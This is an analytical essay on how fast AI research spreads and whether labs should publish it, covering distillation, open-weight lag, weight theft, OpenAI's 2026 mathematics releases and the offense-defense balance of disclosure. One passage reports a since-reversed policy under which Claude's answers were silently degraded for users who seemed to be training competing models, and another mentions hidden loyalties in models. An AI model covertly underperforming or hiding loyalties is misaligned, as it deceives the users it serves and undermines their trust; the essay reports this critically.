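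People disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot on September 30. Moonshot has denied building its models this way. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs or training data that would settle the later claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

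The law is also unsettled. Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and US officials have threatened sanctions over what they regard as theft of intellectual property. Supporters of open models told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*) that such a policy could restrict models whose developers had not copied anyone.

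Better evidence of how much distillation helps followers catch up may come soon. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. If followers have been catching up mostly through distillation, the gap should widen, provided that Anthropic's figure is right and other labs manage the same. If the gap stays the same, the followers' own research probably explains more of their progress.

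### Open weights and the measured lag

A developer that releases a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately. The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is how many months earlier a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. It can differ from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to match today's best model. Nobody can measure that gap yet.

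In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months on average. For the first five months of 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its capability index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The latest measurements cover narrower skills and show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects this work, lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

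These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can, deliberately or not, tune a model to questions they have seen. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, also doubts that a popular index represents the true frontier. It still expects open models to stay close behind in coding, where public data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

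The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, and the lab may have had the model for months by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, recounts Dario Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. An open model that matched Mythos six months after release would be about ten months behind what Anthropic's own staff could use.

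My best guess is that followers trail released models by about six months, though the lag could be anywhere from three to ten. Models that far behind have become much more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

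### Theft

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief its full capabilities faster than the other routes do, and stealing code or research notes may also reveal the method. Rethink Priorities left espionage and leaks out of its case studies because neither seemed to have mattered for models like GPT-3, but the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked a few months later.

By 2026 labs were treating theft as a serious risk. According to Tech Trenches, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights. Nobody can estimate how long knowledge takes to spread through theft, because successful thieves have every reason to hide it. If a lab's computers are easy to break into, withholding a paper achieves little against a determined state.

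### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

Even if no secrets leaked, other developers would eventually match the leading labs' current capabilities because training becomes more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Some of the drop came from better chips, since the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and the rest came from better algorithms.

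They describe an *access effect*, in which a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. They also describe a *performance effect*, in which a given budget buys more performance over time, so the developers with the biggest budgets reach new capabilities first.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, supplies a rate to put into this model. They combined many benchmarks into one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose that a lab spends $100 million on a training run. After t years, the cost of matching the result is

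cost = $100 million ÷ 6^t,

which comes to about $2.8 million after two years and $77,000 after four. A medium-sized company can afford the first figure and a university group can afford the second. That is the access effect. Meanwhile a lab that still spends $100 million after two years gets what would have cost $3.6 billion with the old methods, so it stays ahead. That is the performance effect. If chips also double in value for money over the two years, the follower's bill falls to about $1.4 million.

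The calculation assumes that followers get every improvement as soon as the leaders do, but Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that big developers often keep some to themselves. If labs publish each improvement d years late, and followers have no other way of learning it, the followers' cost at any moment is 6^d times what it would be without the delay. A six-month delay multiplies the cost by about 2.4, and a one-year delay by 6. A rich rival can pay the difference, but a small group may have to wait.

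Leaders also lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has little room to improve and everyone else catches up. Dangerous capabilities often require only a fixed level of performance. Staying ahead doesn't stop others from reaching that level, though it might help with defense.

The sixfold rate is quite uncertain. At an earlier estimate of threefold a year, the follower would pay $11 million after two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the rate for matching an existing model at 16 to 60 times a year, which would cut the cost to between $28,000 and $390,000.

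How much computation a follower saves depends largely on which model it is catching up with. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 148 in January 2026. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 six months earlier with perhaps 86 times as many operations, and GPT-5 had scored 150 with perhaps 11 times as many. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison with it exaggerates how much anyone had learned. Some of Moonshot's saving may also have come from distillation, if the accusations are true. I think a sixfold saving is a sensible middle figure, but it isn't reliable for any particular model.

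### Which methods fit in a paper?

Some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a few pages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out the transformer and a 2022 correction to the scaling laws that changed how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. Both were published. Rethink Priorities estimates that the correction alone cut the computing power needed to match GPT-3 about threefold. A competent team could apply it as soon as they had read it.

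Other improvements, such as better training data, are harder to pass on in writing. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates how much of the progress came from data and how much from model recipes. Patel and Han took one published recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny, with no more than 10^19 operations each, and the study covered only the first stage of training. Still, if something similar holds at the frontier, a lab could publish its model design in full and keep most of its advantage by keeping its data private.

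A method may also be of little use to a reader without a large computer. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations bring little or no gain in small training runs but much bigger gains in large ones. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A paper describing such a design would help a rival frontier lab far more than a university.

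What a paper can always spare its readers is part of the search. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this model, a lab with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of its computing power progresses at about 35% of the leader's speed. Published methods let it skip some of those experiments, but far from all. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can learn from others' work. A follower that learned a new method on the day of a rival's release would also need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The rival would keep making progress during that time, and it could learn from the follower's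 papers too.

### If algorithms matter more than computing power

Algorithms may have become more important relative to computing power since GPT-3. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (December 2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude have usually been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish made the same point that day and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. An estimate from outside Anthropic, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress.

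If Kaplan is right, a published method helps a follower more than it did in 2020. Labs imitating GPT-3 could read the paper but still had to get the chips. If methods now account for most of the difference between a strong model and a weaker one, a follower who learns them gains more and needs less computing power to use them. Anthropic's behavior fits this. McCandlish was willing to reveal roughly how much computing power the company uses, despite the competitive harm, but a month earlier he had defended withholding what was driving its research speedup.

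This argument has two limits. "Algorithmic progress" in this broad sense probably includes better data and large-scale reinforcement learning, which a reader can't reproduce from a description alone. Kaplan also still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it to discover the next method. A trailing lab with all of today's methods but few chips could build a model close to today's best and then fall behind again.

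Some dangers, though, would require only today's best model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) warns that governments may not be able to make published algorithms safe by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have needed more than 10^26 operations.

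## What does the public gain from fast publication?

Rival labs usually catch up within months, whether or not the leader publishes. Academics, small companies, officials and ordinary citizens would otherwise wait longest for the research, so they have the most to gain from fast publication. Supporters of openness expect that errors will come to light sooner, more people will be able to build on the work, power will be less concentrated in a few companies, and society will have time to prepare and take part in decisions. There is good evidence that publication exposes errors and helps other people build on the work, though nearly all of it comes from mathematics. The claims about power and preparation are still supported mostly by argument.

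### Finding errors sooner

A lab's researchers can miss a mistake because they share the same assumptions, or because they want the result to be true. Publication adds readers who know different things and have no stake in the outcome. Sometimes one such reader is enough to catch the mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, objected right away, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The site calls a problem open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

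A year later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders far more to check when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, all produced by an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some might contain errors.

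Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, puts the share at around 45% of the papers. OpenAI's own figure was about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so by either measure more than half of the work had no mechanical check.

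A reader must also check that the code proves what the paper says. Xena gives the example of a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the post gives no reason to expect the other checks to fail. But by November 12, five weeks after the release, nobody had done them systematically.

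OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than 24 hours after posting them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying how results depended on each other. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2%, had a known problem within days. The true share is probably higher, since hardly anyone could have read most of the manuscripts closely by then.

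This may not be a success for public scrutiny, because sources differ on who found the error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says that experts detected it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI is right, it could have caught the error before publishing by waiting one more day, and the withdrawals are evidence of haste rather than of the value of outside readers.

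A clearer case began on September 8, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the proof in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The team needed both the paper and the code to find the mismatch.

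The biggest obstacle to scrutinizing the October release was its size. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, who found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40 pages of abstracts. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their favorite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better than usual.

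Some of these complaints would apply to human mathematicians too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 decoding an important handwritten manuscript, and points out that early versions of human proofs are often hard to read. Readers who get stuck today can ask an AI model for help, which makes each paper easier to read, but someone still has to decide which of the 722 are worth reading.

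OpenAI could have made the job easier. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought it should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, wanted a list of the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI published statistics on its attempts, but a specialist would learn more from the failures themselves, because they help show where the model is unreliable.

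Computer security researchers have argued for decades about when outside scrutiny works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They identify three practices the field now relies on: developers invite people to look for weaknesses, developers act on what those people find, and researchers spread the findings widely, within limits that reduce harm. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, and other designers can learn from a published description what to avoid.

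The same paper repeats a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly. Many people benefit when someone reads shared code carefully, but few have a reason to do it themselves. Software companies partly solve this by paying bounties for reported bugs. OpenAI quickly posted corrections in response to criticism and promised to fund workshops and conferences, which may pay for some of the reading. But it released far more than volunteers could check in a month.

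Mathematics is unusually easy to check. Anyone with the training can test a proof on paper, but testing a claim about a model's behavior may require access to the model, and even outside evaluators such as METR see only what a lab agrees to show them. A published safety report may therefore get less useful scrutiny than a published theorem, even if many more people read it.

### Building on the work

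On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of papers in computer science and biology rely. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the combinations takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so none could do fundamentally better.

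OpenAI's model found an algorithm that solves a problem with m conditions in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O hides a constant that does not depend on n. The exponent contains n multiplied by log log n / √(log n), and that second factor shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. It shrinks extremely slowly. With natural logarithms it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100 of them. The result is therefore a large change in theory and not yet a faster way to solve ordinary problems.

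Other researchers soon improved on the paper. Two days after the release, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) pointed readers to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's version. By then, Bernardo Subercaseaux had also noticed that the result gives a faster way for ordinary computing machines to simulate idealized ones that can guess. About a month after the release, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions.

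These people needed the paper, their own expertise and, in one case, a commercial chatbot, but not OpenAI's internal model. Anthropic posted its own refutation on the same day, so researchers would probably have had something to work from even if OpenAI had not published. But they could not have simplified a proof until someone shared it with them.

OpenAI handled another result from the same day differently. It announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind modern particle physics, but gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. When it later released the Lean code, other groups began within hours to use AI agents to write public explanations, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post by Peter Woit,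 a mathematical physicist at Columbia University. Those explanations could have begun to appear in October, shortly after OpenAI finished its formalization.

However, posting everything does not guarantee that others can use it. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) also describes a rival effort on Yang–Mills theory by Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who had been sharing their work publicly. They said they had an existence proof too, but it consisted of tens of thousands of pages of unchecked AI text, which Woit considered useless. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that independent experts who advised OpenAI on its October 6 release called publication a first step in human understanding rather than the end of it.

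Generalizing from theorems to training methods is risky, because training methods mostly help rivals that already have the chips, data and engineers to apply them. An academic might still learn something from a paper on training, explain it better or find a cheaper variant. Even in mathematics, Impagliazzo told AFP, the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution, and access to the model is the closest others can get to that process (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

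Openness could also leave less work to build on. Bostrom described an old trade-off in economics: ideas spread faster when they are free, but a company that can't profit from its ideas may spend less on finding new ones. A lab that publishes can still benefit, because it has a head start while others learn to copy it, and because talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom was unsure whether a general rule favoring openness would speed up or slow down technical progress. He thought one lab choosing to be more open would plausibly speed it up, especially if it shared theoretical work.

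### Does publication spread power?

If only one company knows how to build the strongest models, it can decide who uses them, for what purposes and at what price. Others can compete with it if it publishes its methods, and they can object in time if it also publishes its plans and evidence of risks.

Bostrom suggested in 2017 that openness might reduce the chance of a small group monopolizing the benefits of AI, though he found its other political consequences more problematic. He was more confident about partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

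Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes the case more forcefully in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but disagrees with the usual conclusion that a few companies should therefore control access. In his view, this leads to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only if they join a secretive lab or get its approval. He thinks this would also be less safe, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

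Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers criticized the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski takes the episode as a sign that a company that controls the frontier begins to govern it. The episode is also modest evidence that publicity can check power, since critics could object to the policy only once they knew about it. Similarly, openness about training might help outsiders notice if someone had given a model hidden loyalties.

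Konwinski's historical comparison is less convincing. Vint Cerf helped design open protocols that let any network connect to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. A newcomer could adopt either at little cost. But by Konwinski's own account, training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can hardly get access to the results. If a lab published its training methods, power would pass from one company to the few others that could afford to use them. That may be worthwhile, because several companies can compete for customers and staff, but it would give ordinary citizens little control over any of them.

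Bostrom noticed the same limit on a smaller scale. Free software can reduce inequality, he wrote, provided that people have the hardware and skill to use it, and it may favor technically sophisticated users. Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, a shared institution with a lot of computing power, advanced models, and public and philanthropic funding. He admits that its budget would not match those of the biggest labs, but hopes that having fewer resources would push its researchers toward ideas those labs overlook. His proposal would spread resources as well as knowledge, but so far there are only arguments that it would work, not evidence.

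The Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing more than 700 files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Paturi, who is helping to organize an independent review of the refutation of his hypothesis, told AFP that releasing a proof is important but does not give others equal access to the tools that produced it. OpenAI also chose the problems, the release date and, for its results of October 26, the reviewers.

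### Time to prepare and a say in decisions

People can't prepare for AI capabilities they don't know about, and most people judge AI by the products they can use, which may be well behind the models inside the labs. The model that produced the 722 manuscripts had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a result OpenAI announced on September 8. On November 29, almost 12 weeks later, Infobae still described the model as unreleased. During that time the public knew what it could do only because OpenAI had chosen to publish its results.

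Labs also take time to announce a discovery. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes a company statement that OpenAI's models produced the Yang–Mills existence proof on September 9, 47 days before the public heard of it. The delay for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was ten days. Neither delay did much harm, because theorems rarely create emergencies. A similar delay could matter much more if the discovery affected jobs, weapons or computer security. Impagliazzo, for example, told AFP that the refutation is not a security threat today, but that extensions of it might eventually require stronger encryption. Because OpenAI and Anthropic published the refutation, cryptographers can start studying that possibility now.

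Mathematicians are the best example of a community that learned about a new capability and responded. Within four weeks, they had changed how OpenAI published its work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 of them signed a statement criticizing the company for leaving no time for proper writing or for citing earlier work. The dispute led to the creation of an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which published recommendations on September 29. It asked companies to explain which model they had used, what instructions they had given it and how much computing time it had needed. OpenAI consulted the group and drew on its advice for the release of October 6, which included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

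Their influence had limits. On October 25 the group recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some people earlier access than others. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI announced its next results the following day with reviewers already in place. The three researchers reviewing the refutation asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it. The advisory group wanted the Yang–Mills details released immediately, but the committee later released the code and withheld the long written proof. Publication gave mathematicians a chance to be heard, but OpenAI still made the decisions. Mathematicians were also unusually well placed to respond, since they could judge the work themselves and OpenAI wanted their approval.

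It is hard to tell whether publishing more would change what the general public expects of AI. People might expect too little because they don't know what the newest models can do, or they might know and still disagree with the labs about what comes next. Publishing more about capabilities would help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

A survey could help show whether missing information explains the differences between lab staff's and the general public's views of AI. It could ask both groups what AI can already do and what they expect it to do in a few years. If the groups disagreed about the present, missing information would probably be part of the reason. If they disagreed only about the future, the cause would be harder to identify. Lab staff may know something about the pace of progress that outsiders do not, such as how much better each internal model is than the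 last, and publishing the trend could then narrow the gap. But people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to join an AI company, and two people can reasonably disagree about whether the same trend will continue. It is plausible but not yet proven that faster publication would make the whole public better prepared.

Fast announcements can also leave people worse informed if the evidence comes later than the claim. OpenAI said its Yang–Mills result included a proof of existence that was part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. After the committee released the Lean code, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the official description of the problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI had proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. The disagreement is about what the theorem means,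 not whether it is true. Outsiders could not examine this point before the code was released, and by then the press had been reporting the claim since October.

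## Does published knowledge help attackers more than defenders?

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 did little harm even when they were wrong. But much else that labs learn is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm people. Attackers can read a publication as easily as defenders can. In software, publication tends to favor defenders because they can often act on it within weeks, although in 2026 people found flaws much faster than others could fix them. In biology, a defense can take years, so the security case for publishing is weaker.

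### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a method for judging whether publishing a piece of knowledge would do more for people who want to cause harm or for people who want to prevent it. They borrow the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Their method leaves out every other benefit of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

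A paper adds nothing to the abilities of attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Other attackers can use the paper only if they read and understand research and have the money and extra know-how needed to turn it into an attack. Attackers can sometimes also misuse knowledge published for defense, for example by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it.

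The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs between parts of the same release. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, while code and model weights help weaker or poorer groups.

On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe again ask who would have known anyway and who can use the knowledge. They then add three questions:

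- How many more people will start looking for a solution once they hear of the problem?
- Does a good solution exist, or is the weakness part of how the system fundamentally works?
- How hard is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it? A company can change the code of its website once for all its users, but a building owner has to replace locks door by door.

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that somebody else would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument, and think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That approach is sensible for people writing shared rules, but it probably overstates what a lab deciding alone can achieve by withholding a paper, because rivals usually catch up within months and one of them may publish.

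### An invented example

Suppose that a lab finds a flaw in a widely used program. All the numbers here are made up. Attackers would find the flaw by themselves in week 40, but they learn about it in week 2 if the lab publishes. Defenders fix it in week 10 if somebody tells them and in week 60 if nobody does. The public is exposed from the week attackers know about the flaw until the week defenders fix it, so

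weeks of exposure = week of the fix − week attackers know,

or zero if the fix comes first.

| What the lab does | Attackers know | Defenders fix | Weeks of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes | Week 2 | Week 10 | 8 |
| Stays silent | Week 40 | Week 60 | 20 |
| Warns defenders privately | Week 40 | Week 10 | 0 |

Publication speeds up attackers by 38 weeks and defenders by 50, so it is better than telling no one. Warning defenders privately is better still because it speeds up only them. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

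Now suppose that a fix takes 200 weeks whatever the lab publishes. Publication leaves 198 weeks of exposure, compared with 160 if the lab stays silent. A private warning also leaves 160, because it doesn't help defenders finish the fix sooner. Silence is better than publication here, but it only postpones the danger by 38 weeks.

With the original numbers for attackers and for silence, publication stops being better than silence once informed defenders need more than 22 weeks to fix the flaw. The choice can therefore depend heavily on a repair time that nobody knows in advance. The example also treats attackers as one group. Without publication, an intelligence agency might find the flaw in week 5 and a petty criminal might never find it, so publishing could make little difference to the agency but help the criminal a great deal.

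### Why software can mislead AI researchers

When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, critics answered with arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse, as they do in information security. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly so that others could build defenses. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same.

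Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software. A programmer can usually patch a flaw within weeks, the patch removes it completely, and many computers install the patch automatically. Software flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers might well have found a given flaw without help.

They argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. This exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful nearly all the time and can't be removed with an update. A public warning might make people more careful, but it could also make them distrust genuine calls.

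Automatic detection of AI output may not solve this problem, because attackers can train their systems to get past a detector. Grover's developers found that the fake articles their detector missed were harder to catch on a second attempt unless they retrained it on many new examples. Even with an accurate detector, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing, and deal with false alarms about real people.

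Defenders may also learn less from AI papers than attackers do. A defender like Facebook employs many AI researchers who could have reached a paper's insight themselves, while a small group of fraudsters could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They called their analysis preliminary, and it rests on reasoning about how attacks and defenses work rather than on a count of cases.

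The comparison with software, where a published flaw can usually be patched, also fails in fields other than AI. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme example, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

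Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge a whole line of research rather than one paper. Some people considered GPT-2 harmless because its users could hardly control what it wrote, but by 2020 later models were already becoming easier to control. The advice matters most for training methods. A paper on cheaper training may not make any particular attack possible, but it lowers the cost of many later models, some of which could be dangerous.

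Their argument dates from 2020, when the main worries about AI misuse were fake text, images and voices. Since then AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, so part of the danger now lies in software security, where the software analogy applies directly. But defenders there may no longer be as fast as the analogy assumes.

### More flaws, and more attacks

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had a slightly lower count for 2026 and counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of it only reflects changes in record-keeping, because GitHub and VulnCheck had expanded their cataloging and added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability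 discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

Attackers use very few published security flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck confirmed attacks on about 1.4% of the flaws published in the first half of 2026. The share was still about 1.4% in November, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers were no more likely to use flaws found with AI, having used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

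But a steady share of a fast-growing total means more attacks. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first six months of the year and had added 1,363 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). That is about 80 a month before July and nearly 200 a month afterwards, though better detection could explain some of the rise. Google, which keeps a much shorter list, counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). In July, however, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported that a US government list showed no increase.

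These figures don't compare published flaws with similar ones that stayed secret, so they can't show how many attacks publication caused. But by Garrity's count, attackers had used 23% of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 on or before the day of publication. Not publishing those flaws would not have kept them from attackers, and it would have left defenders knowing less than the attackers did.

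For other flaws, publication seems to give defenders less and less time before attacks begin. The median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Working attack code shortens that time far more than a description does. KIberblick cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that, where such code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

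Publishing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. According to Greig, Google's analysts think attackers may now find it easier to use AI to compare a program before and after a patch than to search for an unknown flaw. After one company disclosed a flaw in February, Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days and five more groups within a week. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI is increasing attackers' capacity to absorb what defenders publish. This does the most harm to people who are slow to install updates.

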